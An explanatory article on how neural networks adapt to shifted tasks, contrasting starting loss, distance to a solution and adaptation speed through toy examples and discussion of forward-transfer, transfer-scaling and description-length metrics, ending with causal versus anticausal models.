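# Out-of-distribution adaptivity in neural networks

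## What does it mean to be near a solution without having low loss?

Out-of-distribution adaptivity is a trained neural network's ability to do well on a task unlike those in its training after little further training or little change to its parameters. The term is not standard. Researchers use "plasticity", "adaptability", "transfer" and "fast adaptation" for overlapping but different ideas. These ideas all concern how well a network could soon perform, which may have little to do with how well it performs now. A network that scores badly on a new task can need only a small adjustment to do well, while one that scores better can need a much larger change.

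### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It combines input data, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, with these weights to produce an answer. *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for applied mathematicians, uses a toy network with 23 weights. The language models that Gan and Isola examined in *Neural Thickets* (2026) have up to 32 billion.

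The loss is a single number for how wrong the network's answers are over a set of examples, so lower is better. Because the answers depend on the weights, so does the loss. A common picture is a landscape in which every setting of the weights is a place and the loss is the height of the ground there. Training is a search for low ground, and the basic method is gradient descent: compute which way the ground slopes at the current place, move all the weights a little way downhill, and repeat. As a rule for one step,

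new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where the gradient is the list of slopes, one per weight, and η is the learning rate, which the person running the training chooses. A very small η wastes steps. A large one can overshoot the low ground and land on the far slope. In practice most training estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, but the plain version is enough for what follows.

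Large language models are trained in two broad phases, first pretraining on a very large general body of text, then fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a new task. In continual learning, one network trains on a sequence of tasks, or on data whose distribution changes over time. In each case, training starts from the weights the previous phase produced, so it matters where that phase leaves them.

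"Distribution" here means which inputs occur, how often, and with what correct answers. A distribution shift is a change in any of these, and two kinds matter most. In covariate shift (a covariate is an input), the inputs change but the rule for answering them doesn't. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a network that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them, where a cartoon cat still counts as a cat. In concept shift, the correct answers to the same inputs change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions the extreme case of a yes-or-no task with the answers reversed, so that the two tasks directly conflict. "Shifted task" will refer to both kinds.

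Suppose a trained model is given a shifted task. Its starting loss is its loss on that task before any training on it. A solution is any setting of the weights whose loss on the task is below a stated threshold. A task usually has a great many solutions, since quite different weights can give nearly the same outputs. The distance to a solution is how much the weights must change to reach the nearest one, under a stated measure of change. Adaptation speed is how few training steps or examples the model needs to reach a stated loss.

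Those definitions include the word "stated" because "near a solution" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what counts as a solution and how to measure the change. Gan and Isola add random noise of a fixed size to every weight and count how often a model's score rises by at least a fixed margin, so their claims about nearness have a stated radius and margin. Claims about plasticity, a trained network's ability to learn new data well, usually have neither. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on a task and then score it on that task, which is a common way to measure plasticity but gives no distance or step count.

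### Three starting points on one loss surface

Take a network with only two weights, a and b, and let its loss on the shifted task be

L = ½(100a² + b²).

The loss is zero at a = 0, b = 0 and rises in every direction from there, much faster along a than along b, so the landscape is a long narrow trough. The learning rate is 0.01, the target loss is 0.005, and distance means the straight-line distance to the trough's lowest point.

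The slope is 100a in the a direction and b in the b direction. One step of gradient descent therefore changes a to a − 0.01 × 100a, which is zero, and changes b to b − 0.01 × b, which is 0.99b. Whatever a was, a single step removes it. The other weight loses one per cent of its value per step. Here are three models, each with its own starting weights:

| Starting weights (a, b) | Starting loss | Distance to the bottom | Steps to reach the target loss |
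|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 161 |
| (1, 0) | 50 | 1 | 1 |

The model that began at (0, 0.5) takes 161 steps because each step shrinks b by 1%. After t steps, b = 0.5 × 0.99ᵗ and the loss is 0.125 × 0.9801ᵗ. The loss is 0.00501 after 160 steps, which is just too high, and 0.00491 after 161.

Loss, distance and speed rank the three models differently. The model at (0, 0.5) has the lowest loss on the new task, a quarter of the loss at (0.1, 0), but it is five times as far from the minimum and needs 161 times as many steps to get there. So (0.1, 0) is a simple example of a model that is near a solution without having low loss. The model at (1, 0) has by far the highest loss and is farthest from the minimum, yet it gets there in one step.

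The ranking by distance is more fragile than the table makes it look. By the definition above, a model has arrived as soon as its loss drops below 0.005, which happens slightly before the bottom, and the distances on that reading are about 0.09, 0.4 and 0.99. The order survives. Raise the threshold to 0.2, though, and (0, 0.5) is a solution already, at distance zero, while (0.1, 0) still has about 0.04 to travel. The measure matters as much. Express a in units a tenth of the size, so that 0.1 becomes 1, and the three distances to the bottom become 1, 0.5 and 10. That is the same order as the losses, although the network gives exactly the same answers as before. (In those units the trough is a round bowl, and distance and loss can never disagree.)

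### Curvature and sharpness

The example depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as one moves in a given direction. The curvature is 100 along a and 1 along b. At distance d from the bottom of a trough like this one, along a direction with curvature c, the loss is ½cd². A model can therefore be close to a solution and still do badly if it is displaced in a direction of high curvature. High curvature also makes the slope steeper, so the same displacement produces a larger corrective step. Sharpness is the curvature in the most curved direction, here 100, and it measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move slightly in the worst direction.

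Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, set out the general rule for losses of this shape. Each direction behaves separately, and every step multiplies the remaining displacement by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.01, that factor is 0 along a and 0.99 along b. The one-step arrivals in the table occur because the learning rate happens to equal one divided by the curvature along a. At a learning rate of 0.001, the factor along a is 0.9, and the three models need 22, 1,609 and 44 steps, in the table's order. At 0.02, it is −1, so the models at (0.1, 0) and (1, 0) jump between the walls of the trough forever with no drop in loss, while (0, 0.5), the slowest model at both smaller learning rates, arrives in 80 steps.

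At any higher learning rate, the jumps along *a* grow. On a loss of this shape, gradient descent diverges along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The number of steps therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the model. This is also true outside toy models. Cohen and colleagues trained a small image network from scratch in 3,700 steps at a learning rate low enough to stay within the limit throughout, and in 1,000 steps at a higher one.

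Curvature also affects which starting weights are worth aiming for. *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) calls a task hard if gradient descent converges on it slowly, which at a fixed learning rate means its curvature is low. One step can nearly solve an easy task even from far away, as it does from (1, 0). The paper compares two ways to choose a single starting point for many tasks. One minimises the average loss before any adaptation. The other minimises the average loss after one step, and is a form of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017).

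Minimising the loss before adaptation pulls the weights towards the solutions of the easy tasks, because their loss is steeper and rises more for the same displacement. MAML gives the hard tasks relatively more influence, because one gradient step removes much of the loss on the easy ones. Collins and colleagues derived this for linear regression, where the solutions can be computed exactly. In one setting, the easy tasks had five times the curvature of the hard ones, and the hard tasks' solutions lay close together and far from those of the easy tasks. After one step, the starting point chosen for the lowest average loss before adaptation had about three times the excess loss (loss above the best achievable on each task) of the MAML starting point. MAML's advantage was much smaller when the tasks were equally hard or their solutions were arranged differently.

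### Robustness and adaptivity

A robust model already works on the shifted task, while an adaptive model may not work on it yet but soon could. In the terms above, robustness is low starting loss. If that loss is below the threshold, the distance to a solution is zero and the model doesn't need to adapt. Adaptivity therefore matters separately from robustness only when the starting loss is high.

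Experiments on robustness exclude adaptation by design. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models, mostly image classifiers, and tested each on fresh data like its training data and on shifted data, without training it on the shifted data first. For 1,060 models of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, accuracy on a newly gathered test set followed accuracy on the original one almost perfectly along a straight line once the axes were rescaled. Other shifts broke the pattern, including some kinds of added image noise and tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. So for many shifts, a model's ordinary score predicts its starting score on the shifted task well. But two models with the same pair of scores could still need very different amounts of further training to adapt, which the experiment does not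 measure.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers, so any remedy has to include a later phase of learning in which the model gets information about the change. For example, a model that was perfect on the original yes-or-no task gets every answer wrong on the reversed version, and the more confident it was, the higher its starting loss. But if the network's last layer adds up its weighted inputs into a single score, positive for yes and negative for no, then flipping the sign of every weight in that layer reverses every answer without changing the rest of the network. This model is therefore near a solution in terms of how many weights have to change, even though its loss is about the worst possible. It may not be near in terms of the size of the change, since each of those weights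 has to move to its own negative.

### From two weights to real networks

The two-weight example proves that loss, distance and speed need not correspond, but only experiments can show how often and how far they diverge in real networks. A real loss surface is only approximately shaped like a trough or bowl, and only close to a given point. Its curvature also changes during training. In one image network, Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness climb from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 when they trained with extremely small steps. At ordinary learning rates, they found that sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and hover there while the loss keeps falling over the long run, although the trough calculation predicts that the loss will blow up. A shifted task might also displace a large network along thousands of directions at once, with steep and shallow ones mixed in similar proportions for every model.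 Starting loss could then be an adequate stand-in for distance.

An experiment with a small network gives some reason to doubt that starting loss always shows how near a network is to a solution. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) trained a network on tasks that each required fitting a sine wave of random height and phase from ten sampled points. The average of all the waves is zero everywhere, so before the network sees any points from a new wave, it can do no better on average than to output zero. Very many settings of the weights do that. After training with MAML, or with the paper's own method, Reptile, the network also outputs roughly zero at the start, but it then fits a new wave closely within 32 gradient steps. A network that merely outputs zero would have about the same starting loss without this ability to adapt quickly.

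Nichol and colleagues connect this to distance from the tasks' solutions. Many weight settings minimise the average loss, but typically only one minimises the average squared distance to those solutions, and they argue that Reptile moves toward it. They call this argument informal and give it much less weight than their other analysis. Each new wave also comes from the same family as the training waves, so the shift is mild.

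## How do fine-tuning and continual learning measure adaptation speed?

Most measures of adaptation speed summarize a learning curve as a single number. The curve plots a model's loss or accuracy on the shifted task against how much it has trained on that task. It starts at the model's score before this training, and the rest depends on how the model learns. Some measures depend more on the starting score than on the learning.

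The amount of training can mean the number of steps or the number of distinct examples. A model that goes over the same 100 examples fifty times uses few examples but many steps. It makes sense to count examples when labels are expensive and steps when computing time is expensive.

### Reading speed off a learning curve

Three hypothetical networks learn to sort pictures into ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The head-start network is 50% accurate before it trains on the new task, and its accuracy rises linearly to 80% at step 100. The quick learner's accuracy rises linearly from 10% to 80% at step 20 and stays there. The last network has random weights and no earlier training, and its accuracy rises linearly from 10% to 80% at step 100.

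| | Head start | Quick learner | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Steps to 45% accuracy | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Steps to 75% accuracy | 84 | 19 | 93 |
| Accuracy after 10 steps | 53% | 45% | 17% |
| Accuracy after 20 steps | 56% | 80% | 24% |
| Average accuracy over 100 steps | 65% | 73% | 45% |
| Accuracy after 100 steps | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The measure closest to the definition of adaptation speed is the number of steps or examples needed to reach a target loss. If L(n) is the loss after n examples and ε is the target, this number is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, call this the ε sample complexity. They freeze the network and train only a small new network (a probe) on its outputs, so their version measures how usable the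 existing features are rather than how readily the original network's weights adjust. In any version, a robust model that already meets the target scores zero.

Another option is to measure accuracy after a fixed number of steps or examples, k. This requires choosing k instead of an accuracy threshold, and the choice can change which network is ahead. At k = 10 the head-start network is ahead by 8 points, but at k = 20 it is behind by 24.

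Averaging over the curve avoids the choice of a single point. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) introduced the Learning Curve Area for this purpose:

LCA(β) = (Z₀ + Z₁ + … + Z_β) / (β + 1),

where Z_b is the accuracy after b small batches of a task, averaged over tasks. The first term, Z₀, is the accuracy before any training, so a good start and quick learning both raise the total. At β = 0 nothing else is left, and as the survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) points out, LCA(0) is simply average zero-shot performance ("zero-shot" means before any training on the task). A small β therefore favours the head start. Over the first 10 steps the head-start network averages 51.5% and the quick learner 27.5%, while over all 100 steps the quick learner leads.

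The usual measure of plasticity, which Han and colleagues used, is the score after a fixed fine-tuning budget. On the invented curves, a budget of 100 steps gives all three networks the same score, including the one with random weights. If the budget is long enough for every model to finish learning, the scores no longer reflect speed. When scores do differ, the higher-scoring model may have learned faster, started ahead, or had a higher ceiling. A high plasticity score is therefore weak evidence of fast adaptation, though that may not matter to someone who is choosing a pretrained model to build on and wants the best final model.

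### Two meanings of forward transfer

In continual learning, the standard name for the benefit that earlier tasks bring to later ones is forward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define it for a sequence of T tasks as

FWT = the average, over tasks i = 2 to T, of (R − b),

where R is the accuracy on task i just after the network finishes task i − 1, and b is the accuracy on task i of a network with random weights. The network has not yet trained on task i when they take this measurement, so the formula reflects the starting score and contains nothing about speed. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato are open about this. They describe positive forward transfer as zero-shot learning, and suggest testing the network more often, up to once per example, to get a learning curve for anyone interested in speed.

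Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, use the same name for a different quantity. Their benchmark is a sequence of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a window or pulling out a peg, which the network learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). For each task they compare the learning curve with that of a network that learns only that task, from scratch:

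FT = (AUC − AUC_ref) / (1 − AUC_ref).

AUC (area under the curve) is here the average success rate over training on the task, and AUC_ref is the same average for the network trained from scratch. A value of 1 means perfect performance from the first step, 0 means the earlier tasks gave no benefit, and a negative value means they hurt performance.

The two definitions rank the networks in the invented curves in opposite orders. Under the first definition, the head-start network has a forward transfer of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and the quick learner has 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. Under the second, the head-start network has (0.65 − 0.45) / 0.55 = 0.36, and the quick learner has (0.73 − 0.45) / 0.55 = 0.51. Someone who used only the first definition would conclude that the quick learner's earlier training did not help it on the new task.

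The area version also mixes speed with starting performance. The head-start network closes its gap to 80% on the same schedule as the network with random weights, half by step 50 and all of it by step 100, so its 0.36 comes entirely from its higher starting point. This matters less in Continual World, where each task gets its own new output layer. The success rate should therefore start close to zero, and the area should depend mostly on speed and final success.

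The distinction matters on that benchmark, where Wołczyk and colleagues trained on ten tasks in order and then on the same ten again, with a million steps on each. Plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to protect old skills, ended with an average success rate of only 5% because it forgot nearly everything. But its forward transfer was 0.20, about the same as the 0.19 of PackNet, the best method for retaining skills. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, retained far more (60% average success) but learned new tasks more slowly than a network trained from scratch, with a forward transfer of −0.17. The researchers estimated that a method able to draw on the single most helpful earlier task each time should reach a forward transfer of 0.46.

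*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) gives another definition of forward transfer, which is accuracy on a task straight after training on it, minus the accuracy of an independent model trained on that task alone. Both invented networks score zero by this definition. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, lists two formulas in a single table. It uses the change in a task's reward from one stage of training to the next for non-robotic environments, and the normalised area for robotic ones. Because definitions vary, readers can learn very little from a forward-transfer figure without its formula.

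### Effective data transferred

The benefit of pretraining can also be measured in data, by comparison with a network trained from scratch. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on English text. They compared each pretrained model with a from-scratch model of the same size. If the pretrained model reaches loss L after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python, and the from-scratch model needs D_F + D_T characters to reach L, then the extra D_T characters are the effective data transferred.

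In their example, a model with 40 million parameters fine-tunes on 300,000 characters of Python, and D_T is roughly a thousand times that amount. Where fine-tuning data is scarce, they found that a power law fits:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where N is the number of parameters, and for transfer from English text to Python k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Put the worked example into the law and D_T comes out at about 475 times D_F, so there it agrees with the reading from the graph only to within a factor of about two. The small α means that pretraining helps most when there is least to train on. Ten times more fine-tuning data raises D_T by only about half, and the ratio of D_T to D_F falls by a factor of 6.6.

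This measure also includes the benefit of a lower starting loss. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated the law down to a single character of Python, which is practically zero-shot, and estimated that pretraining a model the size of GPT-3 was equivalent to 370 million characters of Python. At that point, the benefit comes entirely from the starting loss. They also trained every model until its loss on held-out data stopped improving, so D_T measures how much data a model needs, regardless of the number of training steps. D_T can be negative, as it was for their smallest models, which did worse with pretraining than without it when Python was plentiful.

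The size of the benefit depends partly on the curve that researchers fit. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) instead uses a joint formula for the loss,

L = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E,

where p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and the other letters are fitted constants (α and β are not the ones above). Here pretraining shrinks the factor in front of f^−β, which is equivalent to multiplying the fine-tuning data by a fixed amount however much of it there is. Under the law of Hernandez and colleagues, that multiplier shrinks as the data grows. The 2024 paper reports the loss formula directly, on the grounds that converting it to effective data makes it needlessly complicated.

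### Prequential code length

Another approach adds up a model's mistakes as it learns. Give the model the first example, record its loss on the correct answer, and only then let it train on that example. Do the same with the second example, and so on. The total is the prequential code length ("prequential" is a contraction of "predictive sequential"):

code length = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(correct answer to example i),

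where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives that answer after training on the examples before i. An answer with probability ½ costs 1 bit, and one with probability ⅛ costs 3.

It is called a code length because it is the size of a message. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same questions, but only one has the answers. She sends each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions. Both copies then train on that answer, so they stay identical. An answer takes few bits if the model gave it a high probability. At the end, the other person has all the answers and the trained model, without having received any weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used this method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compressed the labels to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed size.

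The plain total has a drawback as a measure of adaptation. If even the best model makes some errors, the total keeps growing for as long as the data lasts. Whitney and colleagues therefore subtract a tolerance. Their surplus description length is

SDL = Σ max(0, Lᵢ − ε),

where Lᵢ is the expected loss when the model meets example i and ε is the loss that counts as solving the task. On a learning curve, it is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at ε.

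This area depends on both starting loss and learning speed, so two models that differ in both can have the same area. Suppose one model starts 8 bits above its final loss and loses 10% of the remaining excess with each example. Another starts 2 bits above the same final loss and loses 2.5% of its remaining excess per example. With ε set at the final loss, the area is the starting excess divided by the fraction lost per example, so it is 8 / 0.1 = 80 bits for the first model and 2 / 0.025 = 80 bits for the second, although the first learns four times as fast. After ten examples, the first has accumulated 52 bits of excess and the second 18, so a comparison that stopped there would favor the second.

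Whitney and colleagues found cases where the ranking of inputs reversed as the number of training examples grew. They trained probes to recognise MNIST digits from raw pixels, from the features of a network trained on other pictures, and from the compressed codes of a network trained to reconstruct the digits. With 60 examples, the compressed codes gave the lowest loss, at 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the picture features and 1.54 for the pixels. With 31,936 examples, the compressed codes gave the highest loss, at 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the picture features and 0.10 for the pixels. To reach a loss of 0.1, the picture features needed 3,395 examples and the pixels needed the whole set, while the compressed codes never reached it. No input had reached 0.1 with 60 examples, so at that point the measures based on a loss threshold correctly gave only a lower bound and did not rank the inputs.

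Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapt the idea to fine-tuning language models, where the best achievable loss is usually unknown. For each training example, they subtract the final model's loss on fresh test examples. The remainder, called the excess description length, estimates how much generally useful information the model learned from the data, and it averages zero for random labels. It can't rank models by adaptivity, because it is near zero both for a model that already performs at its final level and for one that starts badly and never improves. Surplus description length separates these two, since the surplus grows without limit for a model that never reaches ε.

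If a training run passes over its data only once, the sum is easy to estimate by adding up the loss on each batch before the update, which an ordinary training log already contains. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this method to estimate how much information a trained model holds, but warns that the estimate is not rigorous. A theorem in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports part of that interpretation. It shows that prequential regret, the excess of the code length over the loss of a fixed comparison model, is an upper bound on the information needed to describe the trained weights, given the distribution of weights that the training algorithm tends to produce. This measure of speed is therefore fairly close to a measure of distance, but the distance is in bits and need not correspond to how far the weights moved.

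### What distorts comparisons

Learning rate is the most obvious problem. A different rate can reverse a ranking, as in the two-weight trough, so a comparison at a rate that suits only one model is unfair to the others. Hernandez and colleagues used settings tuned for training from scratch on English text. They tried a few other learning rates and saw no improvement for larger models on small datasets, but they say these tests were not comprehensive, and they leave open whether better tuning would have prevented the harm that pretraining did to small models. Han and colleagues checked more carefully, varying the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used to fine-tune one group of models to see whether their result depended on these settings.

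Measured adaptation speed also depends on the goal a method is tuned for. Wołczyk and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise average success over all tasks, which drops when a method forgets earlier ones. For methods that protect old weights, this favoured strong protection, which slows new learning. Their negative forward transfer is valid for those settings, but weaker protection would probably have improved it.

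A new output layer can hide what the rest of the network has learned. For CIFAR-100, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each task its own final classifier, which can only guess until it is trained. Zero-shot accuracy can also be near chance with a shared output layer. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) reports zero-shot forward transfer close to the 10% of random guessing on digits with scrambled pixels, and attributes this to the network not having trained on the correct labels for the new task. Such a score does not show how many more training steps the network needs.

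Language models normally keep the same output layer, since every answer is text, but they have a similar problem. A model may know the answer but not the expected format, such as a fixed phrase before the answer. Donoway and colleagues show with a simplified model that learning the format produces rapid early improvement, which is easy to mistake for learning the task. They recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer. In the reinforcement learning benchmark Continual World, the algorithm empties its store of experience at each change of task and collects new data by acting at random. In some cases, this made transfer poor even from a task to itself.

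It is hard to compare the learning speed of models that end at different accuracies. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent for Real-Time Strategy* (2022) divides a continual learner's performance over its learning curve by that of a single-task learner, and notes that a ratio above one can mean faster learning, a better final level, or both. The normalised area has the same weakness. Suppose a network with random weights climbs in a straight line from 10% to 80% accuracy over 100 steps, while another network climbs in a straight line from 10% to 100%. The second network gets a forward transfer of 0.18, although at every step both have completed the same share of their eventual improvement. Counting steps to a threshold avoids this problem only if both models reach the threshold.

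The choice of threshold can also change which network ranks as faster. The curves of the head-start network and the quick learner cross at about 54% accuracy, so the head-start network reaches any lower threshold first and the quick learner reaches any higher one first. A researcher who sees the curves before setting the threshold can therefore choose which network ranks first. Whitney and colleagues advise fixing a benchmark's task, threshold and training algorithm in advance. One way to set the threshold is to train a large model on the raw data and use the loss it reaches, which guarantees that the target is attainable.

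### What recent language-model benchmarks report

Research on continual learning in language models in 2026 mostly follows Lopez-Paz and Ranzato in its choice of metrics. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, lists average final performance, forgetting, backward transfer (the effect of new tasks on old ones) and forward transfer as its four main metrics. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), which uses ten biomedical text datasets in eight different orders, reports the same metrics but gives no separate figure for forgetting. Neither paper lists speed as a separate metric, so any information about it would have to come from forward transfer.

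In most cases, forward transfer can't measure adaptation speed. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) defines it as zero-shot accuracy on a task the model has not trained on. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026) describes it as the effect of earlier tasks on learning new ones, but cites Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, whose formula covers only performance before the model starts learning the new task. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports two variants, one relative to the base model's zero-shot score and one relative to the score of a model trained on the single task, so neither uses learning time as its reference point.

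*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) does measure speed directly. It trains BERT and ALBERT, two older and fairly small language models, on artificial reasoning puzzles. It defines forward transfer as the number of passes through the data needed to reach 90% accuracy on a problem in the first setting, divided by the number needed in a later one. A similar ratio that compares each network with the random-weights network, using steps instead of passes and a 75% threshold, would be 4.9 for the quick learner and 1.1 for the head-start network. Outside language, *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) also defines forward transfer as how fast a network learns the final task compared with learning it from scratch.

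Some older work outside language models reports the starting score and later learning separately. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, tested small networks on shifted artificial data before any adaptation and again after adaptation to a few samples. Pilly (2022), in *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)*, separately reports a 7.5-fold increase in learning efficiency and a 3.5-fold improvement in forward transfer for a simulated driving system.

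Two of the 2026 language-model papers come close to measuring adaptation speed. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) records each task's score before and after training on it. It also computes an area over training steps, but for forgetting rather than learning. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) reports zero-shot forward transfer and the "immediate adaptation gain", which is the score just after training on a task minus the score just before. Reporting both separates the starting score from the improvement, but doesn't show how long the improvement took. The quick learner and the network with random weights would both have a gain of 70 points, although the quick learner took 20 steps and the other network took 100.

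## Can two models start with the same loss on a new task and adapt at different speeds?

Two models can have the same loss on a new task and need very different amounts of training to learn it. The clearest demonstration uses two tiny models that make identical predictions before the task changes, so they start with the same loss on the new one. They differ only in how they store the probabilities behind those predictions.

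### The same probabilities stored in two ways

Suppose X is whether it is raining and Y is whether a passer-by has an open umbrella. Rain causes people to open umbrellas. A causal model stores P(X), the probability of rain, and P(Y|X), the probability of an open umbrella given rain or no rain. An anticausal model stores P(Y), the overall probability of an open umbrella, and P(X|Y), the probability of rain given an open or closed umbrella. In either model, multiplying the two parts gives the probability of each combination of weather and umbrella. With enough data from one distribution, both models learn the same combined probabilities, so they have the same loss on any test data.

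In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) use the umbrella example and conjecture that the causal model adapts faster when the distribution changes. They assume that a change in the world usually affects only one or a few mechanisms. If the weather turns wetter, P(X) changes, but people respond to rain as they did before, so P(Y|X) is still correct. They prove that the expected gradient on a part that is still correct is zero. The causal model therefore has to relearn only P(X), which has N − 1 free parameters if each variable has N possible values. In the anticausal model, P(Y) and P(X|Y) are both out of date, and together they have N² − 1 free parameters.

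Bengio and colleagues tested this with N = 10, using 100 starting distributions and 100 random changes to the cause for each. Both models used the same learning rate. The causal model typically adapted faster, with the largest gap in the first 10 to 20 examples, and the two eventually reached the same loss. They then used adaptation speed to infer which variable is the cause. They add up each model's losses as it adapts and favour the causal direction whose model has the lower total. Apart from the base of the logarithm, that total is the prequential code length. Because the starting losses are equal here, on average any difference between the totals comes from the learning.

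All of these experiments changed only the cause, which is the case where the argument for the causal model is strongest.

### Why squared distance matters

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that counting parameters doesn't prove the conjecture, because the standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent typically depend on how far the parameters have to move rather than how many have to change.

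The analysis uses averaged stochastic gradient descent. The model takes one gradient step on each fresh example, and after T steps the result is the average of all the weights along the way. If the learning rate is c/√T, then

expected excess loss ≤ (D/c + cB²) / (2√T),

where excess loss is the loss above the lowest achievable, D is the squared straight-line distance from the starting weights to the nearest minimum, and B is an upper limit on the length of the gradient.

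The proof tracks the squared distance to the minimum. One step with learning rate η affects it in two ways:

- It lowers the squared distance, on average, by at least 2η times the current excess loss. This holds because the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its surface never passes below the surface, so the downhill direction always points at least partly towards the minimum.
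- It raises the squared distance by at most η²B², because a step can overshoot.

Since the squared distance starts at D and can't fall below zero, the excess losses over T steps add up to at most D/(2η) + TηB²/2. Dividing by T and setting η = c/√T gives the bound. Because the loss is convex, the loss at the averaged weights is also no higher than the average of the losses.

B is 2 for both models, so with the same c and T, only D can differ between them. With the best c for each model, the bound simplifies to B√D/√T, so the number of steps needed to guarantee a given loss is proportional to D.

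### When the cause changes

The distance between two models depends on which numbers are used to represent their probabilities. Le Priol and colleagues use logits. A variable with K categories has K logits, which are converted to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Le Priol and colleagues shift each set of logits to have a mean of zero before measuring distance.

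Their Proposition 1 shows that after a change to the cause,

D(anticausal) ≥ K × D(causal).

This follows from Bayes' rule, log P(x|y) = log P(x) + log P(y|x) − log P(y). If only P(X) changes, the centred logits for X given any y must change by exactly as much as those for P(X). The causal model makes this change once, while the anticausal model has to make it K times, once for each value of Y, and also correct P(Y).

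In the umbrella example, suppose people open an umbrella with probability 0.9 in the rain and 0.1 in dry weather, and the probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The odds of rain then rise from 1:1 to 9:1. In the anticausal model, the odds of rain given an open umbrella must rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the odds given a closed one from 1:9 to 1:1. With two categories, the squared distance is half the square of the change in log-odds, so each of these ninefold increases contributes (ln 9)²/2, or about 2.41. The causal model has only one such change, so its squared distance is about 2.41. The anticausal model's is about 5.98, because it has two such changes and a further 1.15 from moving P(Y=1) from 0.5 to 0.82.

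Both models start with an excess loss of 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the causal model takes 5 steps to get below 0.01 nats, and the anticausal model takes 20.

Le Priol and colleagues ran a larger experiment with K = 20. They drew 100 starting distributions at random, gave each a random new distribution for the cause, and tuned each kind of model's learning rate for the best result after 100 examples. The two models started with the same excess loss on every new distribution, but the causal model's average loss fell much faster. Across the runs, models that started closer to their minimum tended to have lower loss after 100 steps, as the bound suggests.

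### When the effect changes

The conjecture fails for some changes to the effect. Le Priol and colleagues consider changes that give Y a new distribution independent of X. For example, a promotion might lead most passers-by to carry open umbrellas whatever the weather. The causal model's P(X) is still correct, but its P(Y|X) has to change for every value of X. In the anticausal model, P(Y) has to change, and P(X|Y) has to become the same for every Y.

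Proposition 2 gives the difference in squared distance exactly:

D(causal) − D(anticausal) = (K − 1)(‖s* − c‖² − R²).

Here s* is the new set of logits for Y, and c and R are a point and a radius that depend on the original distribution (this c is not the constant in the learning rate). The causal model is closer to its minimum only if s* lies inside the ball of radius R around c. If X and Y were independent before the change, R is zero and c is the old set of logits for Y, so any change puts the anticausal model closer to its minimum. The anticausal model only has to correct P(Y), while the causal model has to make the same correction K times, which is the reverse of what happens when the cause changes.

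In the K = 20 experiment, R was small compared with the typical distance from c to s*, and the anticausal model adapted faster on average, but its advantage was smaller than the causal model's after changes to the cause. When Le Priol and colleagues averaged over five changes of each kind, the causal model was still faster. These advantages also depend on how they generate the starting distributions. In a second set of distributions, where each value of X made only a few values of Y likely, the causal model was only slightly faster after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect.

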